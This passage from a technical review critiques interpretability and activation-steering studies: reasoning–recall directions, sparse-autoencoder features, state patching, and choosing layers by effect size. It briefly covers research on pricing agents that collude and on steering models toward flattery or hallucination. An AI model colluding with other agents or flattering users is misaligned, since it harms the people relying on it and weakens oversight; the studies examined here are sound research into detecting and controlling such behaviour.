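| MMLU-Pro | Over 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options each | Divided between the two |

The researchers had GPT-4o score each MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1, then put questions above 0.5 in the reasoning group and the rest in the recall group. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of the user's turn, just before the model starts its answer, and subtracted the average for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions. The result, r, is the mean-difference direction v before scaling to length one.

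The main objection to this direction is that the two groups of questions differ in wording, subject and format as well as in the reasoning they require. One such difference comes from the scoring instructions, under which GPT-4o adds 0.5 if a question contains numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for unit conversions, and subtracts 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. A question with a number and one calculation step therefore scores 0.8 and counts as reasoning.

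Reasoning in words earns no points under the rules. One sample question in the instructions asks whether a neighbour can recover damages from the owner of an apartment building. According to the sample analysis, this takes multi-step reasoning, but the question still scores 0.35, which puts it in the recall group. The direction could therefore track numbers and calculation more than reasoning.

Three of the paper's authors also scored 100 of the questions, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's. Because they followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, this agreement shows that different raters apply the rules consistently, but not whether the rules measure reasoning.

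Hong and colleagues argue that the direction does not reflect superficial word patterns, because it separates the groups across formats, subjects and languages. In two-dimensional plots of activations from a middle layer, a straight line divided the reasoning questions from the recall questions in all four base models. Both halves of MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, so format can't explain their separation, and both groups include questions in languages other than English. But GSM8K and MGSM consist of calculations, and the scoring rules favour calculations in MMLU-Pro, so the plots cannot distinguish a reasoning direction from an arithmetic direction. A better test would compare recall questions about dates and quantities with logic puzzles without numbers.

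*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) makes a similar objection to all directions read at a single layer. An activation mixes what the model computes with the surface form of the input, so a probe can rely on the vocabulary or format of one dataset. The paper therefore studies changes in the activation, because subtraction weakens surface information that stays constant. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests layer by layer whether a fixed direction fits the distinction between reasoning and recall. It describes that distinction more cautiously, as a difference in how a task is framed.

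### What the projection tracks

Hong and colleagues' layer profile shows the cosine similarity between each question's activation and the direction at that layer, rather than Cohen's d. In all eight models, the cosine was mostly positive for reasoning questions and mostly negative for recall questions, especially in the middle layers. The profiles of the base and instruction-tuned versions closely matched in every family except OLMo2. The researchers infer that the direction may form during pretraining, before instruction tuning.

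A cosine profile cannot replace an effect-size profile, because it leaves out the spread within each group. If the two groups' average cosines are 0.3 and −0.3, the effect size d is 6 when both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 1.5 when both have a standard deviation of 0.4.

The sign of the cosine needs care too. Hong and colleagues suggest that questions with a projection near zero need both reasoning and recall, and they report that two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, lie near the boundary between the groups. But zero is not always halfway between the groups. If μ_R and μ_M are the average activations on reasoning and recall questions, the midpoint along v is

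(|μ_R|² − |μ_M|²) / (2|μ_R − μ_M|)

The midpoint between the two averages projects to zero on the direction only if the averages have the same length. If their lengths are 10 and 8 and the distance between them is 4, the midpoint projects to 4.5 and the group means to 6.5 and 2.5. Both means are positive, even if the direction separates the questions cleanly. The opposite signs in the middle layers suggest that the midpoint was close to zero there. At other layers, the profile could look weaker just because the midpoint has moved.

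According to the paper's opening figure, projections correlate strongly with how well a model generalises, but the reported correlations are with GPT-4o's scores for the questions. On MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation was 0.840 for the LLaMA3-8B base model and 0.752 for the Mistral-7B base model. The scores are GPT-4o's ratings of what each question demands, so they don't measure whether LLaMA or Mistral can solve new versions of it.

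The same scores had sorted the MMLU-Pro questions into the groups that defined the direction, so some correlation was inevitable. If a projection separated two equal-sized groups perfectly but had no relation to the scores within each group, the rank correlation would still be about 0.75. The coefficients alone are therefore weak evidence for the gradual spectrum that Hong and colleagues describe. Their plot is better evidence, because the projections rise from one score to the next.

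### Steering with the reasoning–recall direction

To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers steered the base models by adding αr to the activation of every token in the question at one layer. They used positive values of α for reasoning questions and negative values for recall questions, and chose the size of α in steps of 0.05 using separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after steering.

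| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
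| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy never fell, but the gains were uneven. They averaged almost 8 points on each half of MMLU-Pro and 1 to 3 points on each of the other benchmarks. Many of the smaller gains are close to what chance could produce. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of 1.5 points, although comparing answers to the same questions before and after steering gives a more precise estimate of the gain.

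The pushes were small. An α of 1 raises the projection by the full gap between the group means, as a single-direction patch does on average. The plots of accuracy against α run from −0.10 to 0.15, so the largest push is about a seventh of that gap. If d were 3 at the steered layer, an α of 0.1 would move the projection by 0.3 standard deviations. But the researchers pushed every token of the question, while a patch often changes only one.

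The experiment closest to the original hypothesis used GSM-Symbolic, which takes 100 problem templates from GSM8K and creates 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details. As α rose above zero, all four models improved on both benchmarks. As it fell below zero, accuracy dropped more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where it rose slightly at α = −0.05. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K during training and partly answered it from memory. A simpler explanation also fits the result. The models may be less sure of their answers on the altered problems, in which case almost any disturbance would lower accuracy more on those problems. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length would help decide between the two explanations.

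The researchers also collected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B answered wrongly and whose projection had the opposite sign to the one their score implied. In one question, about the speed of a sound wave whose frequency is four times higher, the model divided the speed by four, although frequency does not affect it. Steering towards recall produced the right answer. Across the 184 questions, steering raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could only rise because the model had answered every question in the set wrongly, and random guessing among ten options would get about 10% right. A full comparison would also count the correct answers that the same steering makes wrong.

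The steering results support the claim that pushing along the direction shifts performance on these benchmarks, but they do not show that reasoning happens at the steered layer. The paper neither names that layer nor compares it with others, and the push remains in the residual stream, where it can affect every later layer. The paper also reports no random-direction control, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on this particular direction.

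The word "mediated" in the title also implies that the model's reasoning depends on the direction. Removing the direction would test this. The paper gives a formula for removing it, but its accuracy results come from adding positive or negative multiples of r.

A small replication with Llama-3.2 models, done at a training bootcamp, also found higher accuracy after steering. The most effective layer differed between models. The replication's author says it still lacks some baselines, including random vectors and separate patches of the reasoning and recall activations.

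### Vectors from solved and unsolved problems

*Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) avoids the contrast between maths and trivia by comparing activations within a single task. The positive examples were problems the model had solved. The negative examples were either problems it had answered wrongly or strings of 75 random characters. Højer et al. decided against asking the model for a wrong answer, because giving one on request might count as good reasoning.

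They calculated what they call a control vector from the differences between positive and negative activations. It was either the average difference or the first principal component, the axis along which the differences vary most. They added the vector only at the middle layer, because earlier work had found this was enough to change a model's output strongly.

Two small Pythia models improved slightly at completing sentences with the right name, as in the earlier example of Mary and John. Most of the benefit came when the names appeared in one order, which suggested to the researchers that the vector encoded word position. The larger Mistral-7B-Instruct improved on bAbI, a set of simple deductions such as inferring that Gertrude fears wolves because Gertrude is a mouse and mice fear wolves. It also improved on GSM8K. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white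 fibre. The model answered 2.5 bolts before steering and 3, the correct answer, afterward.

The GSM8K gain came with a negative multiplier, −2.6 in the robe example. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers pushed the model away from good reasoning, but they had to find by trial which sign helped. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the main axis. If the researchers used this form, they removed the average difference between solved and unsolved problems and kept the axis along which those differences varied most.

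Højer and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how much steering changes the model's probabilities for the possible answers. They expected it to grow in proportion to the multiplier, but in Pythia-2.8B and on bAbI it grew with the multiplier's square. Almost any small push, including one along a random vector, would produce this pattern. KL divergence is zero without steering and is never negative, so it has a minimum at that point and normally rises quadratically on either side.

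A vector from bAbI raised accuracy on GSM8K almost exactly as much as one from GSM8K itself, and the GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI. This transfer is the researchers' best evidence that the tasks share something. But if the negative examples were random characters, the shared property could just be coherent text. The main text includes no comparison with random vectors, and because the researchers steered only the middle layer, their results cannot show whether that layer is special.

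### Inserting a few words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested how far a few characteristic words could explain features selected by contrasting reasoning text with other text. The written-out reasoning came from s1K, which contains 1,000 difficult maths problems, and General Inquiry, which contains 6,000 questions from many fields. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text.

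The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer, each with both reasoning collections, which makes 14 configurations. In each one, the researchers recorded every feature's highest activation in 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 other texts, each 64 tokens long. They ranked the features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100 as candidates. For most of the models, this meant choosing 100 out of 16,384 features. The insertion test then had three steps:

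1. Find the words or word fragments that activate a candidate most strongly in the reasoning texts.
2. Insert a few of them, usually three, into 500 texts without reasoning.
3. Calculate Cohen's d between the feature's activation with and without the insertions.

The researchers tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as placing them at the start or scattering them through the text, and kept the largest d for each feature. They called a feature context-dependent if even this d was below 0.2 or not statistically significant. The table gives the average d after insertion and, in brackets, the share of context-dependent features. The last three rows are additional tests outside the 14 main configurations.

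| Model and layer | s1K | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 1.27 (21%) | 0.98 (17%) |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.54 (55%) | 0.66 (44%) |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 1.04 (25%) | 0.70 (36%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 1.40 (10%) | 1.08 (21%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 1.41 (10%) | 0.91 (22%) |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 1.47 (11%) | 0.76 (28%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 0.90 (23%) | 0.52 (41%) |
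| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 0.91 (17%) | 0.61 (33%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 0.29 (54%) | 0.29 (57%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.28 (44%) | 0.21 (57%) |

In the main configurations, d ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 and averaged 0.97. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens at least weakly. Although the three inserted tokens make up less than 5% of each text, they changed the features' activity about as much as it originally differed between reasoning and other texts.

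Keeping the best of eight attempts inflates d slightly. With 500 texts in each condition and no true effect, the standard error of d is about 0.06, and the largest of eight independent values would average about 0.09. This inflation is too small to explain a mean of 0.97, but it matters more for the Gemma-2 models, where the effects were only 0.21 to 0.29.

The study also reports the size of the activations for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. Inserting the tokens raised the mean from 416.5 to 549.8, which closed 94% of the gap to the mean of 558.3 in real reasoning texts. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, which closed only 36% of the gap to the median of 144.2 in reasoning texts. A small number of very active features may therefore account for much of the apparent match.

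The choice of reasoning text also affected which features ranked highest. In the Gemma-3 models, the top-100 lists from the two collections shared only 11 to 32 features at the same layer. If these features tracked reasoning in general, the lists should overlap much more. The choice of measure made less difference. When the researchers ranked features by AUROC instead of d in one configuration, 95 of the top 100 still responded to inserted tokens.

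### Counterexamples and steering

The researchers then examined up to 20 context-dependent features in each configuration, 248 in total. They used Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, to propose what each feature might detect and to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should keep the meaning but leave the feature inactive. A text without reasoning counted if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5%. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three valid examples of each kind.

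None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 117 examined in the three additional models. One feature responded to first-person accounts with words such as "effectively", "thoroughly" and "first". It was active on someone's description of stocking an office break room, but inactive on a worked subtraction problem about stickers that didn't contain those words.

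This is good evidence against a simple reading of these features, but the test is very strict. A language model searched for exceptions, and a few were enough to reject a feature, even if it tracked reasoning well in ordinary text. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable, since a plan for ironing shirts in a sensible order arguably contains reasoning, and some paraphrases turn a chain of planning into a plain statement of its result. Every feature failed, so the experiment doesn't show how a genuine reasoning feature would score.

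In a small steering experiment, the researchers took the three features with the highest d for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on s1K. They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Without steering, the model scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. Steering one feature lowered these scores to 20.0% and 13.6%, and steering another lowered them to 10.0% and 20.2%. Steering the third lowered the GPQA score to 33.3% but did not change the AIME score.

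No feature improved accuracy. The abstract reports "minimal changes", but two of the GPQA scores fell below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Such strong steering may have disrupted the model's output in general. The experiment used only one steering strength, so it does not show whether steering as weak as Hong and colleagues' would have helped.

### What the insertion test means for the reasoning–recall direction

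The study of sparse autoencoders gives a mathematical reason why contrasts tend to pick out recurring words. It writes the activation on a reasoning text as

h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents the many ways of wording and ordering the same reasoning. It varies randomly around zero and spreads over many other directions. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes activity with weight λ, which in this model reduces every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero.

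With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.9. If g spreads over 1,000 directions, its typical coordinate is about 0.03, well below the cutoff of 0.1, and less than 0.2% of its squared length survives. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the varied content. If g spreads over only ten directions, about 59% of its squared length survives.

Averaging, which Hong and colleagues used instead of a sparse autoencoder, also removes content that varies from text to text, as in the earlier example with yes-or-no answers. Here g averages to zero, so if the other texts average zero along these axes, the mean-difference direction is exactly the direction of the cue.

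The experiments do not refute the reasoning–recall direction, because they tested individual features rather than the direction itself, and a mean-difference direction can combine many features. The study leaves open that information about reasoning could be spread over many of them. It also compared written-out reasoning with web text, whereas Hong and colleagues compared two kinds of question before the model had written anything. Words that models use while reasoning, such as "wait", are therefore an unlikely explanation for their direction. Results for the models closest to theirs are mixed. The insertions had little effect in Gemma-2-9B, which both studies used, but a larger effect in Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the LLaMA3-8B that Hong and colleagues studied.

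Hong and colleagues' accuracy gains do not show that the direction separates reasoning from recall either. According to the sparse-autoencoder study, steering a feature that detects "wait" can make a model write the word more often and change how it continues, even if the feature does not represent reasoning. Similarly, steering along a direction that only marks arithmetic could improve answers to arithmetic problems.

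A researcher could easily adapt the insertion test by adding irrelevant numbers to recall questions, for example by asking for the capital of the USA on behalf of a tourist with 3 bags and 12 dollars. They would measure how far the numbers move the projection at the last token towards the average for reasoning questions, and compare this with the effect of adding an equally long phrase without numbers. The opposite test would use logic puzzles without numbers. If the numbers closed most of the gap between recall and reasoning questions, and the puzzles had projections similar to those of recall questions, the direction would mainly mark arithmetic.

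## Choosing a band of layers by effect size and swapping whole states

Hong and colleagues compared different questions, so topic and wording may explain part of the separation they found. In StateSwap, Gao and colleagues removed most of that difference by asking the same multiple-choice question in two ways. They then used an effect-size profile to choose which layers to intervene on, and patched the whole state at those layers rather than a single direction.

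### Two prompts and an untrained token

The support prompt instructs the model to reason step by step and pick the correct options. The elimination prompt is the same except that the model must pick the wrong options. Both have the same answer key, because naming the three wrong options out of four also identifies the right one.

The researchers added a special token to the model's vocabulary, placed it at the end of every prompt and compared its activations. They never trained this state token, so it has no meaning of its own, but it can collect information from the rest of the prompt through attention. They padded the shorter instruction to put the token at the same position in both prompts. Its random starting vector hardly mattered, since outputs for 40 questions were almost identical across five random seeds. Adding the token changed accuracy on MedQA-CH, a set of 1,015 Chinese medical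 questions, by at most 0.3 points.

Both prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the separation between them comes from the framing of the question, not from reasoning itself. It might reflect little more than the word "correct" or "wrong" in the instruction. Gao and colleagues also considered comparing prompts that ask for a direct answer with prompts that ask for reasoning first. Those were easiest to tell apart in the middle and late layers, but a classifier could have relied on broad differences in how the model planned to respond, so they chose the narrower contrast.

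### From slices of the activation to a band of layers

The layer profile uses the paired form of Cohen's d, because every question appears in both framings. Gao and colleagues did not compute it on the whole activation. Their procedure at each layer was:

1. Cut the activation into overlapping slices of w neighbouring coordinates. With w = 6, the 3,584 coordinates of Qwen-2.5-7B give 3,579 slices.
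2. Project each slice onto a direction and compute the paired d between the elimination and support values.
3. Average the largest absolute values of d in the layer, then average the results over several slice widths. This is the layer's score.
4. Keep every layer that scores at least 80% of the highest score.

The researchers ran the procedure with the mean-difference direction of each slice and also with random directions, which use no information about the framing. They made the random directions by drawing a single random vector and cutting it into matching slices. A random direction typically captures 1.7% of the length of a given difference in 3,584 dimensions, but about 41% in six dimensions. Slicing therefore makes a consistent shift detectable even along a random direction.

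Because individual coordinates have no special status, the neighbouring ones in a slice need not belong together, and a different choice of axes could produce a different profile. Averaging only the largest values also favours slices whose values are large by chance. With 50 pairs and no true difference, the largest of 3,579 independent values of d would be about 0.5.

Gao and colleagues calibrated the profile on 50 questions that they did not use in the tests. They set the threshold at 80% because the layers above it showed the clearest separation in two- and three-dimensional plots of the activations. They did not tune it for accuracy. In both models, the selected layers formed an unbroken band: layers 11–20 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21–40 of 40 in GLM-4-9B. They call both bands intermediate and report that separation weakens towards the end of the network, but GLM-4-9B's band covers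 the entire upper half of the model, including the last layer.

### How reliable is the band?

To test whether the separation could arise by chance, Gao and colleagues shuffled the framing labels ten times and recomputed the profile. The shuffled scores stayed low at every layer and slice width, while the real labels produced a peak in the middle layers. Because the shuffled profiles also average the highest-scoring slices, this control accounts for slices that score high by chance. It may not fully account for the fitting of the mean-difference direction, because they held the projection settings fixed while shuffling. The plotted scores are rescaled, so they show where the separation is largest but not how large d is.

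A second check, on Qwen alone, recomputed the profile for each of 500 bootstrap resamples drawn from 1,000 questions. With mean-difference directions, the ten layers with the highest average scores were exactly those in the band, layers 11–20. With the random direction, the top ten were the same except that layer 9 replaced layer 15.

The peak's location was much less certain. It was layer 12 with mean-difference directions and layer 19 with the random direction. With mean-difference directions, the first and tenth layers differed by 0.095 on the rescaled measure, less than the width of any of their 95% confidence intervals. The data therefore support a band of separable layers in Qwen, but which layer is the peak depends on the choice of direction.

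### What the swap changes

For each question, the researchers stored the state token's whole activation vectors under one framing and wrote them into the run with the other framing after every layer in the band. They did this in both directions, and the model then generated its answer as usual.

For the first token of the answer, swapping the whole band in Qwen is equivalent to swapping layer 20 alone. The state token is the last token of the prompt, so no other prompt token can attend to it. After the swap at layer 20, its activation equals the donor's regardless of what happened at layers 11–19. The swaps at those lower layers matter only for later tokens, which attend back to the state token.

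In GLM-4-9B, the band includes the last layer, whose output directly determines the next token. Swapping in the donor's state there gives the first token of the answer exactly the donor's probabilities. Because the model always picked the most probable token, every patched answer must begin with the same token as the donor's. A swap at the last layer would produce this match in any model, whatever its effect-size profile.

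Gao and colleagues tested the swap on MedQA-CH and on MMLU-17, which contains 4,607 English questions from 17 subjects such as law, mathematics and philosophy. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the swap. The last column gives the overlap between framings, which is the number of questions answered correctly under both divided by the number answered correctly under at least one.

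| Model and benchmark | Support prompt | Elimination prompt | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU-17 | 65.5 → 66.5 | 65.4 → 66.3 | 75.5 → 76.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MedQA-CH | 77.1 → 80.3 | 74.4 → 77.5 | 78.1 → 81.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, MMLU-17 | 66.5 → 69.2 | 68.7 → 72.4 | 73.0 → 78.2 |
| GLM-4-9B, MedQA-CH | 75.9 → 76.8 | 73.5 → 77.9 | 78.7 → 82.5 |

Every figure rose, but some of the gains are small. Qwen with support prompts gained about 47 correct answers on MMLU-17 and 32 on MedQA-CH, while GLM gained only 9 on MedQA-CH. If a swap changes whether m answers are correct, chance alone produces a net change with a standard deviation of about √m. The gain of 32 is significant at the 95% level if fewer than about 26% of the answers changed between right and wrong. For the gain of 9, the limit is about 2%, and the true share was probably higher.

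The gains also varied by subject. With elimination prompts, Qwen's accuracy fell in 9 of the 17 MMLU subjects, including formal logic, abstract algebra and college mathematics. Much of the overall gain came from a 1.7-point rise in professional law, which supplies a third of the questions.

The researchers also plotted transition matrices, which count how many answers went from wrong to right, went from right to wrong, or stayed the same. In both models, more answers improved than worsened. This must be true whenever accuracy rises, so it is not separate evidence of a benefit. The matrices are more useful for showing that the swap changed many answers in both directions, which is not visible from a net gain of one point.

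### Does the swap transfer the framing?

In all eight comparisons, accuracy after the swap was higher than both the recipient's and the donor's original accuracy. On MedQA-CH, for example, Qwen scored 77.1% with support prompts and 74.4% with elimination prompts, but 80.3% when the elimination states were written into the support runs. If the state token carried the framing and nothing else of importance, the swap should instead have moved the recipient's accuracy toward the donor's.

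One possible explanation is that the swap combines two attempts at the same question, as a vote would. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing votes over four runs. On MedQA-CH, a vote over ordinary support and elimination runs reached 80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM. A vote over the swapped runs reached 81.6% and 79.5%, which is 14 and 6 more questions answered correctly. Swapping may therefore add a small advantage to voting.

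The scoring rule suggests another explanation. Each accuracy in the table comes from two runs with differently worded instructions, and a question counts as correct only if both runs get it right. A swap could raise the score by making the two runs agree more often, without making either run more accurate.

The controls for generic disturbance do not show whether random replacements would also raise accuracy, because they measure only how similar the answers are before and after an intervention. The similarity score is the cosine between embeddings of the two answers, reduced if their lengths differ. Its median was 0.88 after the swap, but 0.66 when the researchers set the state token's activations to zero and 0.62 when they replaced them with random ones. The random activations were real states of the same token, drawn separately for each layer, so one replacement could mix states from several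 questions. The swap clearly disrupts the model less than either control does.

A more informative control would take the donor from the same question and framing, but with the other wording of the instruction. Each framing already had two wordings. If this swap raised accuracy just as much, the framing would not be the cause.

Two other controls concern the state token. Swapping the last ordinary token in a prompt without the state token had little effect, with a median similarity of 0.98. When the researchers put the state token before the question or before the answer options, more than 95% of the patched answers were incoherent or unusable. The swap therefore works at one carefully prepared position and provides little evidence about the rest of the prompt.

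The patch copies all 3,584 coordinates of Qwen's activation, including whatever the donor's state contains about the question, the likely answer and the model's confidence, so none of these experiments isolates a direction. The mean-difference direction may account for most of the effect or almost none of it. Comparing a single-direction patch at layer 20 with a whole-state patch at the same layer would measure its share.

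### Other ranges of layers

An appendix compares the chosen band in Qwen with three other ranges. The researchers measured how far each swap moved the model's logits, using cosine distance, and its output probabilities, using KL divergence.

| Swapped layers | Mean cosine distance | Mean KL divergence | 90th percentile of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 0.130 | 1.634 | 6.832 |
| 11–20 | 0.108 | 1.487 | 6.253 |
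| 13–15 | 0.108 | 1.000 | 3.745 |
| 25–28 | 0.131 | 1.636 | 6.832 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that layers 11–20 offer the best balance, because swaps there change the probabilities considerably, disturb the logits less than swaps at layers 3–5 or 25–28, and have more consistent effects than swaps in any other range. These criteria identify a well-behaved intervention, but they don't show that the band is where the framing matters. Outside this band, swaps at layers 3–5 and 25–28 changed the output more, even though the framings were harder to separate there. The comparison also did not include accuracy, which leaves open whether another range would have produced larger gains.

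If the measurements refer to the first token of the answer, only the top layer of each range matters, and the table compares layers 5, 20, 15 and 28. Layer 28 is the last, so a swap there reproduces the donor's output exactly, and 1.636 is the full difference between the two framings. Surprisingly, a swap ending at layer 5 has almost the same effect, even though the token can still read the recipient's own instruction in the 23 layers that follow. The near-identical figures are worth checking before anyone builds on them.

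### Steering along the framing direction

The same researchers also steered both models along a single direction, without the state token. To find the direction, they took the average activation for a support prompt followed by the correct letter and subtracted the average for an elimination prompt followed by the same letter. They scaled this direction to length one and added a multiple of it at one layer at a time. This comes closer to a single-direction test, although the activations come from a different token.

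In Qwen, the sensitive layers largely matched the band. With a multiplier of −2, accuracy on MedQA-CH stayed above 83% at layers 1–7 and 20–26, but fell to between 22% and 26% at layers 13–16, about the level of random guessing. In GLM, the match was poor. The same multiplier lowered accuracy most at layer 20, to 28%, and had strong effects at layers 11–24, but left accuracy above 70% at layers 26–35, which are all inside the band. A multiplier of +2 did have some effect there, with accuracy of 77% to 79% at layers 25–30, compared with 74% at layer 1.

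These results mainly measure how easily a push disrupts the model at each layer. A push of fixed length is also relatively weaker where activations are larger, as they often are in later layers. Testing random directions of the same length would show how much of the pattern is specific to the framing direction and how much comes from the layers.

### Using d to choose a single layer

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, the 2026 study of pricing agents, also used d to choose where to intervene, but settled on a single layer, layer 18, based on both separation and steering results. Its appendix reports the strongest separation between collusive and competitive reasoning at roughly layers 12–22. According to the main text, separation was also high at the beginning and end of the network, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix.

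They compared steering at four layers by correlating the multiplier with the agents' prices and with their profit gain, which is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect monopoly.

| Steered layer | Correlation with price | Correlation with profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | −0.91 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 26 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Neither correlation at layer 0 is statistically significant, and judging by the p-values, the researchers tried only four multipliers there, compared with seven at the other layers. Correlations also measure how consistently the outcome changes with the multiplier, not how much it changes. At layer 18, the change was large, with profit gain rising from 0.01 at a multiplier of −50 to 0.78 at +50, compared with 0.44 in the unsteered model.

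The experiment supports layer 18 as a good place to steer these agents. It is weaker evidence that d can be used to find such a layer, because the researchers had already used steering results to choose layer 18. They also tested only two layers from the range with the strongest separation, so a neighbouring layer might work just as well.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the method more directly. They ranked layers by separation alone, then checked how well steering worked in the top-ranked ones. Their measure, the discriminability index d′, equals Cohen's d when the two groups are the same size. They studied five behaviours, including flattery of the user and a preference for short-term rewards, in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five steering strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour. Using only the layer with the highest d′ took 5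 runs, and using the top three took 15.

The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut achieved. For the last column, the researchers used separate validation questions to pick the best of the top three layers.

| Task and source of the activations | Highest d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
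| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Separation was thus a useful guide in most settings, but it failed in some cases that the medians don't show. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote free text, steering it towards hallucination with vectors from the last prompt token raised the score from 0.28 to only 0.44 at the layer with the highest d′, compared with 0.97 at the best layer. In the multiple-choice test of flattery, steering at the top-ranked layer lowered the same model's score from 0.86 to 0.82.

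Hundia and colleagues compared their shortcuts only with the full search, so it is unclear how much ranking layers by d′ helps beyond avoiding the worst ones. If steering works well across a broad range of middle layers, a fixed middle layer or three random ones might also achieve much of the best improvement.

Earlier work used separation to predict which behaviours can be steered, not which layers to steer. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that datasets with a higher d′ showed larger steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar result across several model families, but stressed that it is a correlation. They left open whether models use the separation or whether it is only a geometric property of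 the activations.

Other researchers set a threshold on separation. In *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), Gao and colleagues steer at every layer where the steering vector, used as a classifier on the data that produced it, has an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples that the classifier labels positive.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate criteria to choose layers for detection and steering. The researchers detect a behaviour at the single layer where detection works best. For steering, they add each layer's direction in turn, measure the effect on the output, and choose the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect. They steer a block because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers.

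## When the separation peaks at one depth and the patch works at another

Hundia and colleagues found that steering usually works well at the layer where two groups of activations are furthest apart. Two preprints on numbers in language models report a different pattern. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) is about how models represent the size of a number, and *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) is about the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers. In both studies, pushing activations along a number direction affected the model's comparisons most at layers earlier than the one where the numbers were arranged most clearly.

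### A profile of distances

Neither layer profile uses Cohen's d. Both come from representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares two tables of distances. In the number-size study, the calculation at each layer had three steps:

1. Put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 40 is a quantity", and average each number's activation over the sentences.
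2. Measure the distance between every pair of averages, which gives 325 distances.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these distances and the distances that a theory predicts.

If a model spaces numbers evenly, 100 and 1,000 should be ten times as far apart as 10 and 100, whereas logarithmic spacing should make the two distances equal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation with logarithmic spacing was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better at every layer in the upper half of both Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

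RSA uses distances in all 4,096 dimensions, whereas d measures separation along one direction, so a high RSA score doesn't guarantee that any single direction captures the arrangement. The RSA results therefore apply to effect-size profiles only by analogy. Both measures describe how activations are arranged, not how the model uses them.

Cacioli argues that a model can have a clear arrangement without being able to use it. Durations and distances were also logarithmically spaced, but Llama and Mistral compared them no better than chance. The questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may instead have failed at converting units. Mistral also scored only 50% when comparing numbers written as digits, because it kept choosing the same answer position. But Cacioli reports that it scored at least 99.9% on such comparisons in the boundary study, which balanced the order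 of the options, so the earlier failure probably came from the prompt.

### Pushing along the number-size direction

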